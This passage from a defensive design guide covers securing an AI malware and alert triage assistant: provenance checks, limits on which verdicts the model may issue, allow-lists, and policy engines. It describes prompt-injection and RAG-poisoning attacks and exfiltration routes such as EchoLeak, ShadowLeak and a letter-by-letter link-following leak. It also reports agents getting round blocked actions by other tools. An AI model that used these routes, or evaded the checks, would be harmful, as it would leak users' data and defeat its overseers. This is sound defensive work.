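A *provenance check* tests a claim against something the attacker could not easily have written. Before the model reads the evidence, ordinary software runs this check and marks each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. The model then receives facts and claims in separate fields.

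A valid digital signature is the clearest example of a verified fact. The maker of a program computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a private key. An organisation that Windows trusts issues a certificate linking the matching public key to the maker's name. The checking software recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone has changed the signed contents. Text inside the file that names a well-known company as the signer does not prove that the company signed it.

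The table applies the idea to three claims the triage assistant might encounter. A claim is unverified if the software can neither confirm nor contradict it.

| Claim | What the software checks | Verified if | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named company made this file | The signature and the name on its certificate | The signature is valid and the names match | A valid signature names someone else |
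| This is a particular version of a known product | The hash, size and version format in a product database | The hash matches a known copy | The size or version format is impossible for that product |
| These failed logins are an approved test | The company's own schedule of tests | The schedule lists that source and time | The schedule rules out a test at that time |

A matching size or version format is not enough to verify the second claim, because an attacker can imitate both. For cloud logs, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends that the software that links events never read client-supplied fields in raw form. It warns that a report might otherwise adopt the attacker's framing, and that analysts may trust invented details because the rest of the report is accurate.

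#### What the checks can get wrong

A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the program is harmless. Attackers sometimes steal signing keys and can also misuse genuine administration tools. A missing signature is equally inconclusive, because plenty of legitimate open-source software has none.

The check must also not rely on text the attacker can write. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a checker that read the record of an agent's run to work out where a value came from. Planted lines in the expected format made it reclassify 94 percent of flagged runs as "known" on banking tasks and 99 percent on office tasks. A hardened version reduced both figures to zero and still detected as many violations. These were general agent tasks, but a malware checker that accepted a vendor's name from a file's strings would make the same mistake.

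A wrong "verified" mark could be especially damaging, because models tend to accept reassurance from their tools. Liu and Gao gave models code to audit and notes from an analysis program, some of which they had falsified. False notes that a missing safety check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, since the models often looked for the check and found it. The difference appeared again in a planned replication with seven new models.

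#### How much the checks would help

Choi and colleagues propose provenance checks but do not measure them. The closest tests involve source code, where a claim can be checked against the program itself.

Liu and Gao had a model check each note against the code in a separate call, then showed the auditing model which notes had failed. On 300 unseen pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring and did not reduce accuracy when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Their best prompt instruction initially looked even more effective, but its benefit disappeared on new data.

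In another paper titled *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested defences against misleading code comments. They found that prompts helped little and that a separate analysis of the code alone helped more on some systems. When they removed unverifiable comments beforehand, less than 3 percent of attacks succeeded. They did not let the attacker revise the comments to get around this last defence, so a persistent attacker might do better. A security team should keep the removed text for its analysts, as it should with records that a filter flags.

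These results make provenance checks a reasonable choice for malware analysis, but they do not show how often the checks would work. The checks may help less with malware because a compiled file often contains nothing that can confirm or disprove its claimed purpose.

### Which verdicts the model may issue alone

Checked evidence is useful only if it limits the verdict. The company can add four rules in software outside the triage assistant's model.

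#### A benign verdict needs evidence the attacker could not write

Under this rule, the model must cite the facts behind a benign verdict, and the software accepts the verdict only if at least one of those facts comes from a verified field. The software should also list which facts are enough to support a benign verdict for each kind of alert. Otherwise the model could cite something true but irrelevant, such as the time of the alert.

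Canale's results show that a citation alone is not enough. His models had to cite the log events they relied on, and every event they cited was in the evidence. But they still closed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that the earlier software had detected.

In the test by Choi and colleagues, this rule would block any benign verdict based only on the planted story. It would also hold back harmless files whose origin nobody can verify. As a hypothetical example, if the company receives 300 unfamiliar harmless files a week and cannot verify the origin of 20 percent, analysts have 60 more files to check, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each. The company can reduce this work by storing the hashes of files that an analyst has cleared.

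A stricter design would have software calculate every verdict. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) had six models list claims about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, and a fixed formula then calculated a verdict from those claims. The formula's verdicts were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than those the same models gave when asked directly. The formula raised alerts on 12.8 to 35.4 percent of the harmless Windows files, compared with 0.3 to 18.5 percent for direct verdicts.

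The formula did not account for who could have written the evidence behind each claim, so this is not a test of provenance checks. It does suggest letting the model judge the file and using software only to veto an unsupported benign verdict.

#### The model may raise an alert's priority but not close it alone

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a mistaken escalation wastes an analyst's time, while a closed alert may get no further review. The models that Liu and Gao tested were also better at checking false alarms than false reassurance. Both findings support giving the model more freedom to escalate alerts than to close them. This goes against common practice, since *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that close harmless alerts automatically to reduce analysts' workload.

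Canale measured the cost of different limits in a simulated run with 39 detected attacks.

| Who may close alerts | False alarms reaching analysts per day | Detected attacks left without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, freely | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite, only with high confidence and below a risk limit | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4, freely | 3.3 | 12 |

The limits on Flash-Lite kept six attacks from being missed but added 4.6 false alarms a day. They depended partly on the model's stated confidence, which is a poor safeguard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was high for the false benign verdicts that Choi and colleagues obtained, and the small models that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

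His complete system combined evidence from several logs before any model processed it, and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Across three runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks, but it lost four attacks in three new runs.

Forbidding closure altogether would have added about 12 false alarms a day in the first three runs, or two hours of work a day at ten minutes each. It would have caught no more attacks in those runs and four more in the new ones.

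Reviewing everything also delays the response. In another of Canale's simulations, people who reviewed every alert did 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes and needed only 6 reviews, but it contained only 17 attacks. A real team would see fewer attacks than the simulated company, which had about 49 a day, so a much larger share of its reviews would be of false alarms.

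For the triage assistant, the company could let software close low-risk alerts when a verified fact, such as a scheduled test, explains them. A person would decide the rest. That person needs to see the verified facts as well as the model's summary, because *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* warns that human review fails when the model reads evidence the examiner never looks at.

#### An unfinished analysis counts as suspicious

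Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" closer to benign than to suspicious because it prompts no immediate action from an analyst. The triage plan already avoids this inaction by sending an alert to an analyst when the quarantined model gives no usable answer, which guards against tricks like the Gaslight implant's. The software should also send a file to an analyst if the model crashes, refuses or answers "unknown" and a retry also fails.

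Results from Choi's MARS test support this rule. Eleven files failed with every model and both methods of analysis, and all eleven were malicious. They failed because the software that collected the evidence had no limit on total size, a defect that let it produce several megabytes of text for each file. The failures do not show that anyone designed the malware to cause them.

Apart from those files, 0.34 percent of requests failed. At that rate, 1,000 harmless files would create three or four extra reviews. An attacker could increase that number by submitting many files built to cause failures, so the software should group these failures as it groups filter flags.

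#### Behaviour at run time counts separately

A program's description of itself matters little once analysts see it copy saved passwords to an unknown server in a sandbox. The analysis software should record such actions separately from the file's own text and let them make the verdict more severe. File names and messages that the program creates during the run are still untrusted text.

Harmless behaviour during a run is much weaker evidence, because the program may wait, detect the test environment or need a command from its operator. Choi observed each program for 60 seconds and treated missing run-time evidence as unavailable, not as a sign that the program was harmless.

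In his small test of 14 malicious and 6 harmless programs, when the fixed formula scored the model's claims, run-time evidence raised the number of malicious programs detected from five to seven of seven on Windows but lowered it from six to five of seven on Linux. The median analysis took about three to four minutes per file, versus about 16 seconds for the same model using basic static evidence. The triage assistant should therefore request a run mainly for files whose origin the software cannot verify, and an uneventful run should not be enough to close the alert.

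## Allow-lists for retrieval and outbound connections

Provenance checks compare an intruder's claims with records such as the company's schedule of tests, so they work only if the intruder can't write to those records. Some checks also require sending data out to get outside information, such as whether anyone has seen a file before. An *allow-list* is a list of what the software permits, and the software refuses everything else. A team needs one allow-list for retrieval and another for outbound connections, and people often confuse them.

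| | Retrieval allow-list | Egress allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | Sources whose content the assistant may read | Destinations the assistant may contact |
| Harm it limits | False or hostile text reaching the model | Confidential data reaching an outsider |
| What to ask about each entry | Who can write here? | Who can read what we send here? |

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves the system. The company's notes on earlier cases belong only on the retrieval list, because reading them causes no egress. The permission rules in the next section, rather than either list, determine which commands the assistant may run.

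Fetching a web address involves both lists, because the reply brings new text into the model's context and the address in the request can carry data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that software may make such a request in the background, when it loads an embedded image or previews a link, so the user may never notice. According to PromptArmor, a link preview in Slack or Telegram makes the same kind of request as a click, so data can leave as soon as an agent posts a link. If the triage assistant posts its summaries in the team's chat channel, it therefore needs egress control even if its fetch tool is removed.

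### How an attacker poisons a document store

Many teams connect their model to a store of threat reports, past cases and technical advice. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program called a retriever searches the store for texts relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. The retriever converts the question *Q* and each text *T* into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes a similarity score

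S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the programs that do the conversion. The model receives the *k* texts with the highest scores. The score measures only relevance, so a text by a stranger can outrank one by the company's own experts.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much text an attacker would need to exploit this. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the store without being able to read it or query the model. Each text joins two parts, one written to resemble the question closely enough that the retriever selects the text, and one written to lead the model to the wrong answer when it reads nothing else.

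In one experiment, an attacker planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, fewer than two per million. On a standard set of general-knowledge questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time, although the attacker did not know which retriever the system used. Paraphrasing and a filter for statistically unusual text were not enough to stop the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

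The attacker has to predict the question, which is easier in security work than in most fields because the attacker chooses the domain names and files that the triage assistant will look up. If the attacker registers a new domain and publishes an article describing it as a software company's update server, it may be the only article about that domain.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that solved hacking exercises with the help of a store of 8,651 security write-ups. The researchers wrote false write-ups, which took 30 to 60 minutes each and contained plausible technical claims but no instructions to the agents. When no competing write-up was available, Claude based its strategy on the false claim in all five exercises tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini did so in all nine. Some agents dismissed a real vulnerability, and others pursued one that did not exist.

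Whether the agent accepted a false claim depended mainly on whether it could check the claim. In one full run, the agent retrieved a false write-up but rejected it because the exercise's own code contradicted it. In another, the agent accepted a claim about an outside component that it could not inspect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted. Retrieving from several sources and telling the agent to verify claims both helped when better evidence existed, but less so with newly discovered vulnerabilities.

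The sample is small, and Park and colleagues withheld correct write-ups in some tests. But a company facing a new threat often has no correct write-up either, because criminals can publish a false account before anyone publishes a true one.

### Who may write to an approved source

A retrieval allow-list is useful only if the team knows who can change each source on it. For internal procedures, the company can limit editing to a few people and require a second person to approve each change. Otherwise an intruder with one stolen staff account could rewrite the advice the assistant follows in every later case.

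When the assistant writes a note based on untrusted evidence, the software should label the note as untrusted too. Otherwise, if the assistant copies a hostile username into a case summary and retrieves that summary a month later, the text will look like the company's own work. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this persistence across queries and sessions as a feature of knowledge poisoning.

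Signatures and version records protect approved documents from later changes. A publisher signs each report, and the retrieval software rejects any report whose signature fails verification. The software can also keep every version and give the assistant the latest human-approved one. If the team later finds that a report was false, it can find and reopen the alerts that relied on that version. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that signatures and fixed versions do not address injected instructions. A properly signed report can still quote hostile text or contain a mistake.

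Threat-intelligence feeds, which list suspicious addresses and files, may change every hour, so waiting for approval is impractical. Human reviewers may also miss false entries. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites an experiment in which professional threat hunters were as likely to accept fake threat reports as real ones, and labelled most of the fakes true. Only ten people took part, so the result is tentative. It is safer to import only fixed fields, such as the file hash, date and publisher, and have people read the prose. This leaves little room for embedded instructions, although the publisher can still list a harmless address as dangerous.

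#### Scoring sources by their support

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, argue that checks on a document's content often fail in threat intelligence, because nobody can yet confirm a report on a new threat and attackers can imitate the usual style. They score each document by how much support it has from others. A model compares pairs of documents and draws a weighted link from a newer one to an older one if the newer one continues its discussion. The method then uses PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. For document *i* among *n* documents, the score is

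αᵢ = (1 − β)/n + β Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) αⱼ,

where wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*, the second sum covers all of document *j*'s outgoing links, and β is 0.85. A document thus scores highly when documents that themselves score highly support it. Jia and colleagues also reduce the scores of old documents and add credit for authors with a good record. The retriever first selects twice as many relevant texts as it needs, then keeps the half with the best scores.

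The researchers tested the scoring on five questions about well-known hacking groups. In four cases, the highest-scoring correct source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, the highest-scoring false one scored at most 0.33, and the model answered correctly. In the fifth, the search returned only false documents with low scores, and the model gave no answer. Giving no answer is better than confidently giving a wrong one, but five questions are too few to show how reliable the method is. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring. An attacker who did could publish several documents that support each other, as people have long done to raise websites in search results.

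### Approved sites with unknown authors

A trustworthy owner can run a site where strangers write most of the content. GitHub, where programmers share code, is an obvious choice for a security team's allow-list, but anyone can publish there. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a hostile project description into the model's context.

Allow-list entries therefore need to be narrower than a domain where many people can publish. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, an entry for a domain also covers all its subdomains. If a hosting service gives each customer a subdomain, an entry for the service's domain would approve every customer's site. The tool also accepts entries for part of a site, such as its blog, so a team can approve one publisher's pages.

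In April 2026, Google published a study of the injections that strangers put on the public web. This study is the source of the 32 percent rise in malicious injections that SC Media reported. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month. It includes blogs, forums and comments but leaves out most social media. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand.

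Most of the initial matches were harmless because they were injections quoted as examples in research papers and security articles. Even with a retrieval allow-list, an approved security blog may therefore be one of the most likely places for the triage assistant to encounter such text. The real attempts included pranks, advertisements aimed at AI assistants, and a few crude efforts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading, so a fetch tool needs limits on size and time.

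Google found little sophistication, and it published the increase as a proportion without the number of pages. The study is good evidence that interest is growing, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its assistant will encounter an attack. A search for known phrases would also miss the plausible false write-ups that misled Park and colleagues' agents.

### Queries limited to the user's permissions

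An approved store may contain records that some users should not see. Suppose a junior analyst is allowed to read the alerts but not the notes on an investigation into a colleague. If the assistant searches with its own broad access and only an instruction tells it to withhold the notes, hostile text or a clever question could get it to reveal them.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend applying the user's permissions when the search runs, before any result reaches the model. If a person can't open a record through the normal application, their agent should not receive it either.

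This check is most reliable in the database, where row-level security returns only the rows that the current user may read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document retrieval, cites a test in which this method cut leakage between separate customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures rest on 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, which is weak statistical evidence. A better argument for row-level security is that the model never receives the rows it filters out, so it cannot reveal them.

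The method depends on accurate permission labels. According to the same survey, some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10 percent of the document labels. Permission limits also don't protect records the user is allowed to see, so an attacker can still use hostile text in an alert to try to extract anything the analyst handling that alert may read.

When the triage assistant works through the queue at night, no analyst is logged in, so the software needs another basis for limiting its searches. It could restrict each search to the machines named in the alert and to the few hours before and after the alert. A successful attack would then expose only a small part of the log store. An analyst who needed more data could widen the search.

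### Refusing outbound connections by default

The safest starting point is to block every outgoing connection except the few the assistant needs. The firewall lets the assistant's machines reach only one *outbound proxy*, a server that makes requests on their behalf. The proxy checks each destination against the allow-list, records the request, and refuses it if the destination isn't on the list. Docker's fetch tool for agents has a similar check built in and rejects unlisted addresses before making any network call.

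These controls can work even when the model does not recognise an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude routine-looking instructions that included sending stored access keys to an outside server. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the company's defences against injection had nothing to detect. An analyst who pastes a stranger's instructions into the triage assistant would create the same problem, but a proxy that blocks the destination would still stop the leak.

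#### Name lookups

A machine that is blocked from making web connections can still leak data if it can look up domain names. Before a program contacts a site, the domain name system (DNS) translates the site's name into a network address. If the local DNS server has no stored answer, it sends the query on to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data that a program has put in the name it looks up.

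Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access there, but DNS lookups still worked, and the researchers used them to send out a patient's name and medical assessment from a test conversation. They could also send commands back in. OpenAI had already identified the problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

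The proxy should look up all outside names for the triage assistant, and only after checking that the destination is on the allow-list. The assistant's machines need to resolve only the company's internal names.

#### Redirects and look-alike names

OpenAI notes that many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so a proxy that checks only the first address can approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. The proxy has to check each new destination before following the redirect. A person reviewing the list might also miss a look-alike name, because a Cyrillic letter can look identical to a Latin one, so Anthropic advises using plain ASCII names where possible.

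### Leaks through permitted services

An allow-list can work as intended and still let data out. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an outsider only had to send an email containing instructions for the assistant. Copilot could then put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer, and the user's mail or chat program would fetch that image automatically. The address pointed to an approved Microsoft domain, and a service there completed the transfer. The attack also got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links.

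Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known use against customers.

A similar case in January 2026 involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. Cowork allowed connections to only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. The security company PromptArmor found that hostile text could make the agent upload a user's files to that service under the attacker's account (Willison, 2026). Anthropic responded by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's credential.

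The company now describes each entry on an egress list as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves everything a program can do there. The same problem arose in another 2026 case, when an assistant called Superhuman AI sent the contents of private emails to an attacker's Google Form. It could reach the form because its rules allowed images from Google's document site. Willison credits the vendor with treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

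An egress list should therefore specify an account and a function as well as a domain. SC Media recommends *sealed* tools, in which a separate program holds the credential and builds the whole request. To look up a file's reputation, the triage assistant would supply only the file's hash, and the program would choose the address, add the company's key and return a few fields from the reply. Hostile text could still make the assistant look up the wrong hash, but it could not redirect the request to another account.

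Outbound traffic also has to pass through the proxy. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from the user's inbox. The researchers reported that this worked in every repeated test. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. If the triage assistant uses a fetch tool that its model provider runs, the company's proxy can't control it. The company must either set limits in the provider's product or turn the tool off and run its own behind the proxy.

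### Fetching only addresses the model did not write

An assistant that needs the wider web can't work from a short list of domains. Vendors have instead tried controlling whether the model can compose web addresses, because a model that writes its own could leak a password by including it in one.

OpenAI uses an index of the public web that a crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. An agent may load an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show what information the request would send. OpenAI claims only that this prevents information from leaking unnoticed through the address, not that it makes the page's content trustworthy.

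Anthropic's fetch tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 documentation, these could come from the user, the customer's own tools, or earlier searches and fetches. The company still advised against using the tool in settings that combine untrusted text with sensitive data.

An allow-list that lets a model follow links from pages it has already fetched can leak data. Willison describes how a researcher named Ayush Paul exploited such a rule in July 2026. Paul built a site whose pages offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and got Claude to spell out facts about the user by following them. Every address was on a page Claude had already fetched, so the rule permitted the requests. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links found in pages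 it had fetched.

The choice among existing addresses carries information even though the model writes none of them. Choosing one of 26 links conveys up to

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

or one letter per fetch. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, and accepts that limited leakage would remain. For example, the order in which an agent visits 26 links once each could still convey up to log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits, about 18 letters.

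Anthropic's rule counts text returned by the customer's own tools as part of the conversation, so for the triage assistant, every link in a reported email would qualify. The July fix, as Willison describes it, covers only links in fetched pages. The company should therefore also cap the number of fetches per alert, which Anthropic's tool allows but does not do by default.

### A phishing link that no list contains

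Suppose an employee reports an email that asks staff to confirm their passwords on a site registered the day before. The triage assistant has to find out whether the link is malicious. No egress list can contain the domain in advance, and OpenAI's index is unlikely to include an address that the attacker created for one recipient. Anthropic's rule would permit the fetch because the address is in the email, but it would also permit fetching every other link in it.

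The company can first check its own logs to see whether any employee has visited the domain, which requires no outside contact. Beyond that, it has three options.

| Option | What leaves the company | What the assistant can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the domain in a reputation service | The domain name, sent to the service | Whether others have reported it | A new domain may have no record |
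| Open the link in an isolated browser | The exact link, sent to the attacker's server | Where it leads and what the page requests | The page may look harmless to an analysis tool |
| Refuse to contact anything | Nothing | What the email and internal logs show | An analyst has to finish the work |

#### A reputation service

A reputation service keeps reports on domains, addresses and files. The company can put the service on both allow-lists because it knows the service in advance, and a lookup does not alert the attacker. The software should send only the domain name, since the full link may contain the employee's email address or a personal code. The service still learns something about the investigation from the domain name.

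A bad report is a good reason to raise the alert's priority. A missing report means very little for a domain that is one day old, so the assistant must record the result as "unknown" rather than as evidence that the site is safe.

#### An isolated browser

The software can open unknown links in a disposable browser on a separate network, with no company passwords, saved logins or access to internal systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's browser, by contrast, runs outside the product's sandbox and uses the person's real sessions. The section on sandboxes covers how to enforce the disposable browser's limits.

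Ordinary software should copy the exact link from the email and pass it to the browser, without letting the model edit the link or choose among several links. The request then contains only what the attacker already put in the link. The browser must be able to reach unknown sites, so its security depends on keeping anything worth stealing out of it rather than on an outbound allow-list.

The attacker still learns from the visit that someone opened the link, and a code in the address may identify the recipient. If the software used the logs to decide which links to open, its visits could also reveal whether an employee had clicked. The FIDES guarantee does not cover this leak, so the software should decide by a fixed rule that ignores the logs, such as opening every reported link whose domain has no record.

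The page is hostile input, so only the quarantined model should read its text. The browser can separately report facts such as the final domain and whether the page contains a password field. A form that imitates the company's login page on someone else's domain is strong evidence of phishing. A blank or harmless page is weak evidence either way, because a site can show different visitors different content. Paul's site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, and a phishing site could similarly hide its form from visitors that look like analysis tools.

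#### Refusal

Some links are too risky to open automatically. Opening a link to reset a password or approve a payment might immediately trigger that action, and even a genuine email can contain such a link. The software should not open these links and should send the alert to an analyst, along with the domain, the reputation result and any visits found in the logs.

For most unknown links, opening the page in an isolated browser is better than refusing the link, provided that an uneventful visit is never enough to close the alert. Refusing every unknown link would be simpler to build, but analysts would have to check the new phishing sites that reputation services miss themselves. A hurried analyst might open one on an ordinary work computer with saved passwords and access to the company's network.

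## Permission rules and human approval for tool calls

A *permission* defines what a tool call may do. A sandbox limits where the call runs, but a script inside it could still close every alert in the queue if the sandbox could reach the alert system and the script had a credential for it. The allow-lists for reading and outbound connections don't cover every action either, since the triage assistant can isolate a server without reading a new source or contacting an outside party.

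OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal. The payment system may accept the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

### Least privilege and credentials for one case

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access its task requires. Most of the triage assistant's work is reading, so its credentials should be read-only by default. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends the same for coding agents, with a temporary increase in privilege when a task needs it.

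OpenAI advises against long-lived or shared passwords and keys for agents. In the setup it describes, each task starts with a credential tied to the agent's software and to the person or system that requested the work. The software exchanges this for short-lived credentials, each limited to a specific resource and action. These credentials stay outside the model's context, so hostile text cannot make the model reveal them.

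When an alert opens about two laptops, the triage assistant's software could obtain a credential that lets it read those laptops' logs and expires after two hours. A credential for isolating a machine would be created only after a person approved the isolation, and it would work only for that machine. If something goes wrong, the team has to stop the assistant and revoke its credentials. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a credential valid in another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

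### A policy engine for the triage assistant

A *policy engine* is ordinary software outside the model that permits or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It checks the tool, the arguments and the target, and CaMeL's also checks where the arguments came from. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson consider refusing every unlisted tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as software that can apply such rules at scale.

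Two rules can match the same call and disagree. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a test system in which the most restrictive rule wins. If the possible decisions rank as allow < hold for approval < refuse, the decision for a call *c* is

D(c) = max { d(r) : rule r matches c },

where d(r) is the decision that rule *r* gives. When no rule matches, Yan's system asks the user, whereas a default-deny engine refuses.

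*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a different order, in which the software applies refusals first, then permissions, and sends any remaining calls to a person. Suppose one rule allows any action on test machines and another requires approval for every isolation. A call to isolate a test machine would run immediately under this order but wait for approval under Yan's. The triage assistant should use Yan's order so that a carelessly broad permission can't override a more cautious rule.

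| Tool call | What the engine checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | The machines and hours belong to the alert | Allow |
| Search more widely | The request names the extra machines or hours | Hold for approval |
| Fetch a web address | The link comes unedited from the reported email and passes the fetch rules | Allow, in the isolated browser |
| Run a script | The destination is the sandbox | Allow there, refuse elsewhere |
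| Close an alert | The alert belongs to the current case | Hold for approval |
| Isolate an ordinary machine | The alert names the machine, and the inventory lists it as ordinary | Hold for approval |
| Isolate a critical machine | The inventory lists it as critical | Refuse, and call the engineer on duty |
| Anything else | No rule matches | Refuse |

The engine should take the machine's identity and importance from the company's inventory and ignore any description in the logs, because an intruder could describe the network gateway there as an ordinary laptop. The engineer on duty can still isolate a critical machine using a separate tool that the assistant cannot call. Fixed software may close a low-risk alert without a request from the model when a verified fact explains the alert.

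The rules also need maintenance. OpenAI points out that an update can add a write action to a connection that was previously read-only, so the engine should refuse new functions until the connection's owner has reviewed them.

#### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A rule that checks each call separately can miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hostile text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in that request all look acceptable.

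Their monitor records which sources went into each file, much as CaMeL's labels record where a value came from. It therefore treats the report as containing raw invoice rows, even if the agent copied only part of what it read.

In 120 attack runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, forbidden actions went ahead 52 times without the monitor and 6 times with it. The monitor also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 of 120. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations of this cumulative kind, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The tests repeated only 24 attack scenarios, but the drop is large enough to show that a policy engine needs the history of the case. For example, it is harmless for the triage assistant to copy a log extract into a case note, but not if someone's software then forwards the note to an outside contractor.

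### Why lists of permitted commands fail

Many agents have a tool that can run any command on a computer, and their owners restrict it with a list of permitted programs. The list is only as safe as the most powerful option of any program on it. A text-search program may be able to start other programs, and an interpreter such as Python will run any code it receives. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule permitting some commands. At least two-fifths of those users had permitted an interpreter, which is almost the same as permitting every command.

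Claude Code itself had three such flaws in 2025, all since fixed.

- In August, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reported that the built-in list of safe commands was too broad. An attacker could have the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without the usual confirmation.
- In November, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) described an error in how the software interpreted one text-editing command. The command passed a check meant to admit only read-only operations, but could write files anywhere on the machine.
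- In December, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described misread command options that let an attacker run any code. It scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

To exploit the August and December flaws reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the agent's context. That is an obstacle with a programmer's assistant but hardly one with a triage assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, has seen attacks that allow-lists made easier because the necessary commands were already approved.

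A rule can also fail because it covers one tool but leaves another way to do the same thing. Willison (2026) collects several examples in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In November 2025, Google's programming tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening a protected file of access keys, but the agent, acting on hostile text from a web page, read the file with a general command instead. Google listed data theft through the tool's browser as a known problem that it was working to fix. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could include an image from an outside server, and opening the message could send private data to that server. A safer rule would remove outside images from such messages or hold the messages for approval.

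Agents often look for another route when software rejects a request, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that they are designed to do so. The company should therefore place each restriction at the resource it protects. If the alert system itself rejects any attempt to close an alert without approval, the model can't get around the restriction by switching tools.

#### Narrow functions

Instead of a general command tool, the company can give the model a few functions that each do one thing:

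```
search_logs(alert_id, hours_before, hours_after)
decode_text(record_id, format = base64 | hex)
request_isolation(alert_id, machine_id)
```

The software behind each function checks the arguments and builds the operation itself. It passes the arguments as data, as a parameterised database query does, so a hostile username in a log can't add an option or a second command. In the LogJack test, agents ran planted repair commands because their tool accepted free text. With these functions, a misled model could still call the isolation function on the wrong machine, but it couldn't express most of the planted commands.

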